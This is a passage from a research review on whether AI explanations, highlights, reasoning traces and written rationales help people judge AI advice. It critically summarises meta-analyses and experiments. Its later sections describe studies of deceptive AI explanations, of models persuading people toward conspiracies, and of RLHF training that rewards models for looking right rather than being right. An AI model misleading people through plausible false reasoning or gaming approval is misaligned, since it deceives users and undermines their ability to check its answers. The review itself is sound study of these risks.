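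Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design or reporting distorted the result. The main problems were poor descriptions of how researchers assigned people to groups and the exclusion of participants after assignment. The estimated gain from explanations was 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, and is no longer statistically significant.

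This pattern suggests that weak methods have exaggerated the benefit, but only four of the 33 studies were at high risk of bias, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The pattern was reversed in the comparison with no help, where the effect was 0.62 in studies at low risk of bias and 0.37 in those with some concerns.

The interval of 0.01 to 0.16 may also be too narrow. Haag compared each group that saw an explanation with its control group, and split shared control groups so that no one was counted twice. But groups from one experiment usually share the same questions and the same AI, so their results are likely to be similar. Sixty-eight comparisons from at most 33 studies therefore contain less information than 68 separate experiments would.

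The analyses also define advice alone differently. Schemmer and colleagues treated a confidence percentage as a kind of explanation. Bansal and colleagues showed confidence to everyone who had the AI's help, so under this definition their experiment had no advice-only group and could not contribute to the estimate of 0.07. Haag counted a prediction as advice alone whether or not it came with a confidence percentage, so his estimate mixes what explanations add to a bare prediction with what they add to a prediction with a percentage. Since confidence already helps people find errors, a prediction with a percentage is probably harder to improve on.

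Haag found no significant differences between kinds of explanation. The estimated effect was 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) for feature attributions, 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) for similar examples and −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) for counterfactuals. Only the interval for feature attributions excludes zero, but it lies entirely inside the other two, so it would be a mistake to conclude that highlights work and counterfactuals don't.

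### Explanations and complementary performance

Other pooled analyses compare people and AI systems working together with either working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People helped by an AI system did better than unaided people by 0.64 standard deviations (0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39), so on average there was no complementary performance, which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy.

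People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. One experiment in the collection had people use the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, still below the AI alone. At classifying pictures of birds, they improved from 81 per cent to 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

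AI explanations made no significant difference to complementary performance or to the gain over unaided people. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI systems divide the work. Their evidence for paying less attention to explanations is weaker than Haag's, because they compared results with and without explanations across the whole collection, where the tasks, participants and AI systems also differed. They acknowledge that explanations may help with some kinds of AI and not others, and that they had too few studies to find out.

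Their newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), seems to point the other way. It covers only generative AI, such as language models and image generators. AI agents search for studies, extract the results and update the analysis as new papers appear. By 26 October 2026 it contained 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI help did better than unaided people by an effect size of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI help did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

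The association with explanations comes from comparing assisted people with unaided people, so it can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. Experiments with explanations may have used tasks on which AI advice helped more. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and treat these results as hypotheses for future experiments.

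### Feedback on outcomes

Bansal's and Alufaisan's teams told participants after every answer whether they had been right, which most experimenters don't do. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found such feedback in only 10. They argue that people can't learn when to trust an AI without finding out how its advice turned out, and that the lack of feedback partly explains the disappointing average in that analysis.

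The table shows their estimates of complementary performance, with 95 per cent credible intervals. A positive number means people and the AI together did better than either alone.

| | No feedback on outcomes | Feedback on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Advice without explanation | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |
| Advice with explanation | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

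Complementary performance was 0.60 higher with feedback than without it when the AI gave explanations (interval 0 to 0.94), but feedback made little difference when the AI gave none. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations improve complementary performance only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

A plausible reason for this is that an explanation may contain signs that the AI is wrong, but people have to learn what those signs are. After a few corrections, a reader of beer reviews might notice that the AI tends to err when it highlights only the opening sentence. Without corrections, that highlight would look as sensible as any other explanation.

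Comments from two participants in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues show that they learned only how much to rely on the AI overall. One, judging book reviews, followed the AI for a few rounds and stopped after two wrong answers. The other, judging beer reviews, got several wrong alone and then followed the AI every time. Learning this changes a person's willingness to accept advice but not their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

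The evidence for Berger and colleagues' conclusion is thin. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and the estimate comes from 24 effect sizes. None of the 74 papers reported an experiment that randomly varied feedback, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons. Berger and colleagues checked the other characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the result did not change. But their list of studies with feedback contains 11 publications and 137 effect sizes, while they report 10 and 98 in the text, so it is unclear exactly which results went into the estimate.

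Only five publications on that list involved explanations. Two of them are the experiment on reviews and law questions and the one on incomes and reoffending. In both, people received feedback after every answer, but explanations still did not make them significantly more accurate than advice alone, so feedback is not enough to make explanations useful. In the experiment on reviews and law questions, people who saw only the AI's confidence also achieved complementary performance, probably because Bansal and colleagues had chosen questions on which people and the AI were equally accurate. To find out whether feedback makes explanations more useful, experimenters would have to randomly assign both feedback and explanations, and include a group that gets advice and feedback without explanations.

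### What an average near zero leaves out

An average effect close to zero could mean that explanations almost never matter, or that they help in some experiments and harm in others. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new experiment could lie between −0.59 and 0.74. On a task where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be between a loss of about 6 points and a gain of about 7. Haag's larger collection looks more uniform. When he removed the five most unusual of his 68 comparisons, the average only changed from 0.09 to 0.10, and most of the variation between studies that chance couldn't explain disappeared. But removing extreme results always reduces variation, and explanations may really have had a different effect in those five comparisons.

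The experiments also differ in how often the AI's advice is wrong. It was wrong 16 per cent of the time about beer reviews, 31 per cent about reoffending and 35 per cent on the law questions. By the accuracy formula, explanations that change people's behaviour in the same way could therefore have different effects on accuracy in two experiments. Haag could not test whether the AI's accuracy made a difference, because too few studies reported the necessary figures. Pooling r and w separately would avoid the problem, but researchers would need to report both rates.

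The pooled estimates also don't show whether plausible explanations help more than implausible ones. Most of the experiments compared people who saw explanations with people who didn't, and few measured how sensible the explanations seemed. The average therefore combines highlights that readers found convincing with highlights that confused them. In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations that didn't seem to match the AI's behaviour confused participants, who asked for better ones.

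Because of that complaint, a researcher chose some of the highlights by hand for the main experiment. On the beer reviews, 53 per cent of people said that the hand-picked highlights helped them, compared with 38 per cent for the adaptive highlights that LIME produced. On the book reviews, the figures were 50 and 40 per cent. People rated the explanations only once, at the end, and Bansal and colleagues did not test these differences for significance. People were not significantly more accurate with the hand-picked highlights than with the adaptive ones on either set of reviews.

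## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Highlights and bar charts can only point to information in the review, picture or application, whereas a language model can add facts that are new to the reader. For example, someone who doesn't know how many moons Neptune has can learn it from a chatbot's explanation and then judge a claim about the planet. Written explanations could therefore help people more than highlights do.

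But the added facts may be false, and a model can argue just as fluently for a wrong answer. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave ChatGPT passages from Wikipedia and the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre's 2,326 wins ranked third in major league history. When they asked why the claim was false, ChatGPT correctly wrote that he ranked fifth. When they asked why it was true, ChatGPT wrote that he ranked third according to Wikipedia. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell from the text alone which explanation is right.

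### Explanations and Wikipedia passages

Si and colleagues ran their experiment with GPT-3.5, the ChatGPT model of mid-2023. Eighty people each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims were hard because their writers had tried to fool fact-checkers. One group saw only the claims. Others saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had picked, or ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, or both. (A fifth group saw arguments for and against each claim.)

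ChatGPT worked from the same ten paragraphs and gave the right verdict on 78 per cent of the claims. People were right 59 per cent of the time with only the claims, 73 per cent with the passages and 74 per cent with the explanations. They took about one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half with the passages. The accuracy figures are very different when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT was right.

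| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who saw ChatGPT's explanations accepted 87 per cent of its right verdicts and 65 per cent of its wrong ones, so they did worse than chance on the claims it got wrong. They spent about as long on those claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have become suspicious.

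The near tie between passages and explanations depends on how often ChatGPT was right. It was right 78 per cent of the time, so accepting every verdict would have given higher accuracy than either group achieved. If the figures in the table stayed the same, explanations would give higher accuracy than passages with any model that was right more than about 70 per cent of the time. Current models are far more accurate than GPT-3.5, so a new experiment might favour explanations even if people caught no more of the errors.

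No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict. Each group also had only 16 people, so the one-point difference between passages and explanations has a margin of error of about 8 points.

When people with explanations correctly rejected a wrong verdict, they commented in 41 per cent of cases that the explanation contradicted the verdict. For example, ChatGPT rejected the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. People who followed ChatGPT often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject. Those who rejected right verdicts mostly relied on memory or guesswork.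 One person believed a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz because they had toured the prison years before.

### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured more directly how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. They asked 301 people to judge 40 answers each, estimating from the explanation alone how likely it was that the model's answer was right. Some judged answers that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, an older Google model, gave to multiple-choice exam questions, and others judged answers that a small version of GPT-4o gave to trivia questions.

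The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, which chatbots don't normally display. They measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. The models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60. In the signal detection model, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and 0.3 for the readers. The explanations therefore conveyed very little of the information in the models' confidence about which answers were wrong.

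Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why language models' explanations may be too convincing. First, developers train the models partly on people's choices between responses, and people tend to choose longer and more detailed ones. Second, once a model has produced an answer, it may continue with whatever text best fits that answer, even if the answer was doubtful.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. The shortest responses had about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Short explanations typically had 24 to 34 words, and long ones 64 to 115. People thought an answer was more likely to be right when the text was longer, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word responses.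 Both scores are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers had the models write "I am sure" or "I am not sure" however confident the models actually were.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, to simulate a model that expresses doubt when it should. People got better at telling the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answers, but these did not become more accurate. When they doubted the model's answer, they didn't know which of the other three options to choose. They chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions.

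### Sources and contradictions

The experiment by Kim and colleagues that supplied the gorilla question did include responses with only the model's answer. Each of the 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no or two-option questions. They saw right answers from the model on four questions and wrong answers on the other four, with or without an explanation and with or without links to three sources. The last two columns of the table give the average rating, from 1 to 7, of how well the response justified its answer. Overall accuracy is the average for right and wrong answers.

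| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy | Rating, right answers | Rating, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

When answers came without explanations, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer was often the one that people already believed. Because the test was this hard, the low accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate people are on everyday questions.

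Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Without sources, explanations raised acceptance by 11 points for right answers and 4.6 for wrong ones, which raised overall accuracy by about 3 points. With sources, adding an explanation lowered overall accuracy by about 1 point. Each average is based on about 600 answers, so chance could easily produce differences of this size. If the model were right 90 per cent of the time, the same acceptance rates would give an accuracy of 63 per cent for answers alone, 69 per cent with sources, 72 per cent with explanations and 74 per cent with both.

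Without sources, these plausibility ratings did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Explanations averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. ChatGPT had written both kinds on request, so the explanations for wrong answers may be more polished than those people get when a model makes a mistake unprompted. With sources, responses with right answers scored about half a point higher than responses with wrong ones. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Without sources, 71 per cent wanted to ask one when they saw only a right answer, compared with 28 per cent when it came with an explanation. The figures for wrong answers were almost the same.

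Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source, and links were opened in only about a quarter of the cases where they were available. When the model was wrong, even people who clicked were right only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't. The links may not explain all of that difference, because people who clicked may have been more careful or doubtful to begin with. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the links that chatbots supply.

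Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People were right 30.3 per cent of the time with these three explanations, compared with 16.7 per cent with the other nine, which were consistent. The contradictions were accidental and affected only three questions, so those questions may just have been easier. The result agrees with the comments that Si and colleagues collected, but people still rated the contradictory explanations 5.13 on average, not far below the 5.59 for the consistent ones.

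### Summaries and full reasoning traces

Many chatbots now show a summary of the model's reasoning trace, and some show the whole trace. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested both using ten logic questions in the style of the American law-school admission test, chosen so that the AI scored 5 out of 10. The 559 participants had to consult a chatbot at least once on each question and could send it unlimited messages. The researchers predicted in advance that people would be more accurate with either the summary or the full trace than with only the answer.

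| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| When the answer appeared | At once | With the summary | After the trace, if the person pressed a button |
| Correct answers out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| People's estimates of their own scores | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Appeal (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

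The summaries made people trust the chatbot more and find it more interesting and exciting (the "appeal" score), but did not make them more accurate. This null result is more informative than most because the groups were large. The reported averages and spreads imply a 95 per cent interval for the difference from about 0.4 fewer correct answers to 0.2 more, so any gain in accuracy was probably no larger than 2 percentage points on these questions.

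People who saw full traces got 0.72 fewer questions right than people who saw only answers, but the experiment can't show that the traces caused the difference. GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers used another model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full traces. Both models scored 5 on the chosen questions, but they may have made different kinds of errors or responded differently to follow-up messages. People in the full-trace group also had to wait for the trace to finish, then press a button to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this delay should have helped by giving people time to think for themselves. It could also have hurt if some people read only part of the trace and answered without pressing the button. A better experiment would use one model, show some people its full trace and others a summary of the same trace, and show both groups the answer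 at the same time.

The comparison between summaries and answers alone uses the same model and is much fairer, but it is also flawed because only people with summaries or traces gave ratings after every question. They rated how useful the reasoning was, whether it matched the answer and how confident they were in the answer. Giving these ratings ten times may itself have affected how much they trusted the chatbot at the end.

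In every group, people thought they had got about 8 out of 10 right. The full-trace group had the lowest scores, so it overestimated the most. Within each group, people's estimates barely correlated with their actual scores (about 0.1 or less). The full-trace group still rated the reasoning 79 out of 100 for usefulness, compared with 75 in the summary group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

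People who found the chatbot more appealing overestimated their scores more. Fernandes and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot's fluent text. However, they measured appeal only after the task, and people may have enjoyed the chatbot more because they believed they had done well. People who reported monitoring their own thinking carefully also overestimated slightly more, so asking users whether they check the AI's work is a poor way to find out if they do.

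All three groups scored higher than the AI, which scored 5, so people must have corrected some of its errors. We can't tell whether the AI's help made them more accurate, because nobody answered the questions without it. In their comments, 35 per cent of the full-trace group described mainly taking their answers from the chatbot, and 21 per cent described working out an answer first and comparing it with the model's. In the summary group, the figures were 28 and 29 per cent.

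### What people understand from a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace reads like a person thinking aloud, so readers may assume that each step leads to the next as it would for a person. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this assumption with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had correctly solved 15 school arithmetic problems. The researchers deleted one sentence from a trace, kept the others, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, they concluded that it depended on the deleted one.

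Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions of this kind. For each question, they saw part of a trace and picked which of four sentences, if removed, would change a later one. As a hint, they also saw how the changed sentence would begin.

In one trace, the model works out how far James runs if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters," depended on an earlier one, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that earlier sentence, the model instead wrote about what it should find first. A sensible reader would probably pick the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint, but deleting that one made no real difference, presumably because the problem also gives the length.

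Participants answered 29.0 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The best of the 80 participants scored 48 per cent, and people who took longer over a question did no better. Participants scored 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9 per cent on Qwen3-32B's. The second score is below chance, which suggests that people followed a story that made sense to them but was wrong. On half of the questions, at least 50 per cent of people agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only about 40 per cent of the time.

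This experiment measures whether people understand how earlier steps in a trace influenced later ones, which is a matter of faithfulness, not task accuracy. A reader could follow the arithmetic about James, confirm that he runs 540 metres, and still fail to guess that a filler phrase influenced the next sentence. Levy and colleagues' result is a bigger problem for someone reading a trace to find out why a model behaved as it did than for someone checking a sum.

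Readers react only mildly to errors in a rationale. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to simple factual questions with either a correct or a flawed rationale. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The answer was no in both versions, but the flawed rationale placed Miami in California before concluding that it was not on the West Coast. People accepted 94 per cent of answers with correct rationales and 86 per cent of those with flawed ones. Their trust in the information fell from 4.09 to 3.81 out of 5.

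The researchers also ended some rationales with a sentence about how certain the model was. People accepted 96 per cent of answers when this sentence expressed certainty and 84 per cent when it expressed doubt. The sentence contained no information about the question, but it affected acceptance more than a mistake in the reasoning did.

The answer about Miami was right even though the rationale got the geography wrong, so people who accepted the answer were not mistaken. Sun and colleagues varied the rationales but did not pair them with both right and wrong answers, so they measured whether people noticed flaws but not whether noticing them improved decisions.

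### Whether readers could check the text

Readers were worst at judging answers when they had nothing to check them against. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the people reading answers to trivia questions were told not to look anything up, and they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result for people who could not verify a model's solution. They accepted more of the model's answers, both right and wrong, when they saw reasoning traces or explanations written after the answer.

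Giving people evidence helped, but adding an explanation partly cancelled the benefit. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, when the model was wrong, people with evidence but no explanation were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for people with both. The group with both also saw ChatGPT's verdict, which may account for much of the difference. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the corresponding figures were 32 and 23 per cent. Everyone in that experiment saw the model's answer, so seeing it can't explain the difference.

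Explanations may lead people to skip the evidence to some extent. Kim and colleagues found that when an answer was right, people opened sources 25 per cent of the time with an explanation and 28 per cent without one. When the answer was wrong, the figures were 22 and 28 per cent. But the people who had both Wikipedia passages and an explanation spent slightly longer on each claim than people with passages alone, and many wrote that they had relied on the passages. So an explanation may also influence how people read the evidence.

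The logic questions differ in that they contain everything a reader needs to check the answer. Fernandes and colleagues still found no benefit from summaries, and Bansal and colleagues had found none from short written arguments on similar questions. Checking an argument about a hard logic question may take nearly as much work as answering the question, in which case Fok and Weld's theory predicts little benefit.

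Effort and instructions matter too. The students tested by Lim and colleagues located nearly all the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning, but finding errors was their task. People who only want an answer have less reason to look. In a small preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people who used ChatGPT while thinking aloud opened sources 64 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as the participants in the online experiment.

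## Experiments that change how convincing an explanation is

The most direct way to find out whether a convincing explanation affects accuracy is to keep the advice the same and change only the accompanying text. For the gorilla question, everyone would see the answer "yes", but some would read the fluent paragraph about hair density and others a dull or irrelevant one. If researchers assign the texts at random, a difference in accuracy too large to be due to chance must come from the texts.

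It is hard to change only one property of a text. A more persuasive paragraph may also be longer, vaguer or less truthful. Researchers have varied the style, relevance and truth of explanations, and the results depend on which they changed.

### Neutral and persuasive prose

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) varied the style of the explanations. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, descriptions of real people from two public datasets. For one dataset it predicted whether a student would pass a class, and for the other whether an adult earned more than $108,000 a year. It explained each prediction in response to three different prompts. One asked only for an explanation, another for a brief explanation in a persuasive style, and the third for one in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". The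 researchers used only cases where the prediction was the same under all three prompts.

One case was a 28-year-old executive who worked 28 hours a week. The neutral explanation for the high-income prediction listed her occupation, degree and capital gains, but also mentioned that she worked less than full time. The propaganda version called her "a beacon of success and prosperity" and described the short hours as a strategic choice.

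Of the 320 participants, 80 saw only the predictions, and the rest were split into groups of 80 that each saw a different style of explanation. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right. The predictions were right about 70 per cent of the time.

In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). Reliance on the AI did differ (p = 0.03). It was highest with neutral prose, the only style that raised it significantly above the level for predictions alone. It was lower with the propaganda, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and lower their accuracy, but they found neither effect.

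In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which could explain why accuracy did not rise with reliance. By the accuracy formula, when 70 per cent of advice is right, accuracy stays the same if acceptance of wrong advice rises by 2.3 percentage points for every point rise in acceptance of right advice.

With 80 people in each group, the difference between any two groups is uncertain by about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large fall in accuracy but not against a small one. Among people given either persuasive style, 23 per cent were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31 per cent in the other two groups, but this difference was not statistically significant. People took longer to answer after reading the propaganda, even though timing began only once the whole text had appeared.

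The researchers used software that scores persuasive language to check that the three styles differed. Such software may give a high score to a text that readers find ridiculous. More rhetoric did not noticeably change accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if readers found an explanation more plausible.

### Placebo explanations

In a drug trial, some patients get a pill with no active ingredient, and the drug counts as effective only if it does better than that pill. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) points out that researchers rarely use such a control when they evaluate new interfaces. Yet settings for choosing what comes first in a news feed can make people more satisfied with it, even if the settings do nothing. For explanations, the equivalent of the inactive pill is a placebic explanation, which gives no real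 reason, such as asking to use a photocopier "because I have to make copies".

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used random bar charts as their placebo. They showed 796 people explanations of pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices, and asked which model would be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice.

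Each explanation was a chart of the features that mattered most to the model, such as the number of bedrooms. Some people saw charts from SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method. Others saw charts of the weights in ridge or lasso regression, two simple types of model that many researchers consider easy to interpret. The placebo group saw bars of random length. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

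| Source of the chart | 19 features | 27 features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

With 27 features, people shown SHAP explanations scored nearly 20 points above guessing. The placebo group, who saw random charts, were right 60.2 per cent of the time, so only about 9 of those points could have come from the content of the explanations. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people with random charts chose the model with the lower displayed error, against their instructions. That strategy would give the right answer for 6 of the 10 pairs with 27 features and 5 of the 10 with 19, which fits the results closely. With 27 features, people did worse with ridge regression than with random charts, so a genuine explanation may have drawn them away from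 a simple rule that worked better.

The ranking of the methods is less certain than it might seem from the number of participants, because there were only ten examples and performance depended more on which example people saw than on almost anything else. Choosing the better of two models is also a different task from deciding whether to accept advice.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested "bogus explanations", which sound relevant but have no connection with how the advice came about. Eighty people read the lyrics of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, listened to short clips, and guessed whether each song had finished first or last. They then saw predictions from a fictitious AI system called ABBA-cadabra and could change their answers. The researchers chose the predictions so that half were right and about half contradicted the participant.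 For half of the people, each prediction came with a paragraph written by ChatGPT that presented a randomly chosen line of the lyrics as the main reason for the prediction.

Seven of the 40 people with explanations switched to the system's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 without. Chance could easily produce this difference. People with explanations had also been more accurate before they saw any advice (70 per cent compared with 63), so they may have had less reason to switch. They still reported more trust, with a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 in the other group, but only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire.

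Most of the people who commented on the explanations called them plausible, and none of them remarked that some praised the singer's delivery, although the system supposedly knew only the lyrics, title, artist and country. Both groups had already committed to an answer on a subject where they trusted their own taste, and when the system disagreed, they switched only about 8 per cent of the time. So people can find a bogus explanation plausible and still ignore the advice.

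### False explanations

Chatbots sometimes give the right answer for the wrong reason, and *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the wrong reason does harm. In the experiment, 160 people identified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone classified six pictures alone, then twelve with whatever help their group received, then six more alone. The advice was always right, but the wrong explanations attributed features visible in the picture to the wrong style.

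Afterwards, participants described each style in their own words, and ChatGPT marked the descriptions, in good agreement with two human markers.

| Help with the twelve pictures | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards | Change from first test | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |
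| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |

While they had help, people given wrong explanations were significantly less accurate than people given correct ones (p = 0.021). They rejected more of the advice, all of which was right. They were also 2 points less accurate than people given advice alone, but this difference was not significant.

The results don't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that wrong explanations also damaged people's later ability to do the task alone. In the final test, people who had seen wrong explanations were not significantly less accurate than people who had seen only advice (p = 0.36) or correct explanations (p = 0.085). The group with correct explanations scored 9 points higher, but part of that gap was there from the start, since the two groups improved by similar amounts. Spitzer and colleagues also point out that accuracy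 fell by 23 points when people with wrong explanations lost the AI's help, compared with 10 points for people who had never had help. But it fell by just as much among people who had seen only advice, which is expected because the advice was always right.

There is better evidence that wrong explanations affected what people thought they had learned. People given wrong explanations scored lower when describing the styles than people given advice alone (p = 0.046), but not significantly lower than people given no help. This makes sense if they learned to recognise the styles from the correctly labelled pictures but picked up false beliefs about what defines them. Someone who had to explain the styles in an exam would then do worse than someone who only had to name them.

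*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which false explanations accompanied wrong advice. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote reasons why each of 28 headlines and 28 trivia statements was true and why it was false. The 1,192 participants each rated 20 statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true", saw the AI's verdict, and could then revise their ratings. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only a verdict, such as "This is TRUE", and others also saw the reason.

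Danry and colleagues report that wrong verdicts given with a reason raised belief in false headlines, and lowered belief in true ones, more than wrong verdicts alone did. The comparison is fair because the verdicts were equally wrong in both groups. They also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, which may partly be because deceptive explanations had more room to change people's minds. If a person already thinks a true headline is probably true, an honest explanation can raise her rating only slightly, but a deceptive one can lower it a lot.

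Deceptive explanations were less persuasive when their reasons did not logically support the verdict. Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to spot such arguments. They judged the logic of each explanation themselves, but they also had GPT-4 estimate how likely the public was to think that the reason supported the verdict. GPT-4's estimate is close to a measure of plausibility, and implausible reasons can be expected to persuade fewer people. Checking the logic also doesn't protect people from a valid argument with a false premise, such as the gorilla paragraph. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not necessarily harder to deceive.

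Danry and colleagues mislabel one of their published examples. They list "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and treat the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so anyone persuaded by that explanation would have become more accurate. A single trivia item can't account for the results on headlines, but it shows how much these experiments depend on a correct answer key.

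A conversation gives a model more chances to persuade than a single explanation does. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) cites evidence that models can talk people out of conspiracy theories by presenting a lot of relevant evidence. According to its title, models can also effectively convince people to believe them. A long series of supposed facts may persuade people in either direction because few readers can check them all.

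### Training a model to win approval

Danry and colleagues asked a model to argue for false verdicts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, investigated whether ordinary training could make a model misleading without anyone intending it. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of training chatbots. People judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Because people approve of answers that look right, this training can reward a model for looking right as well as for being right.

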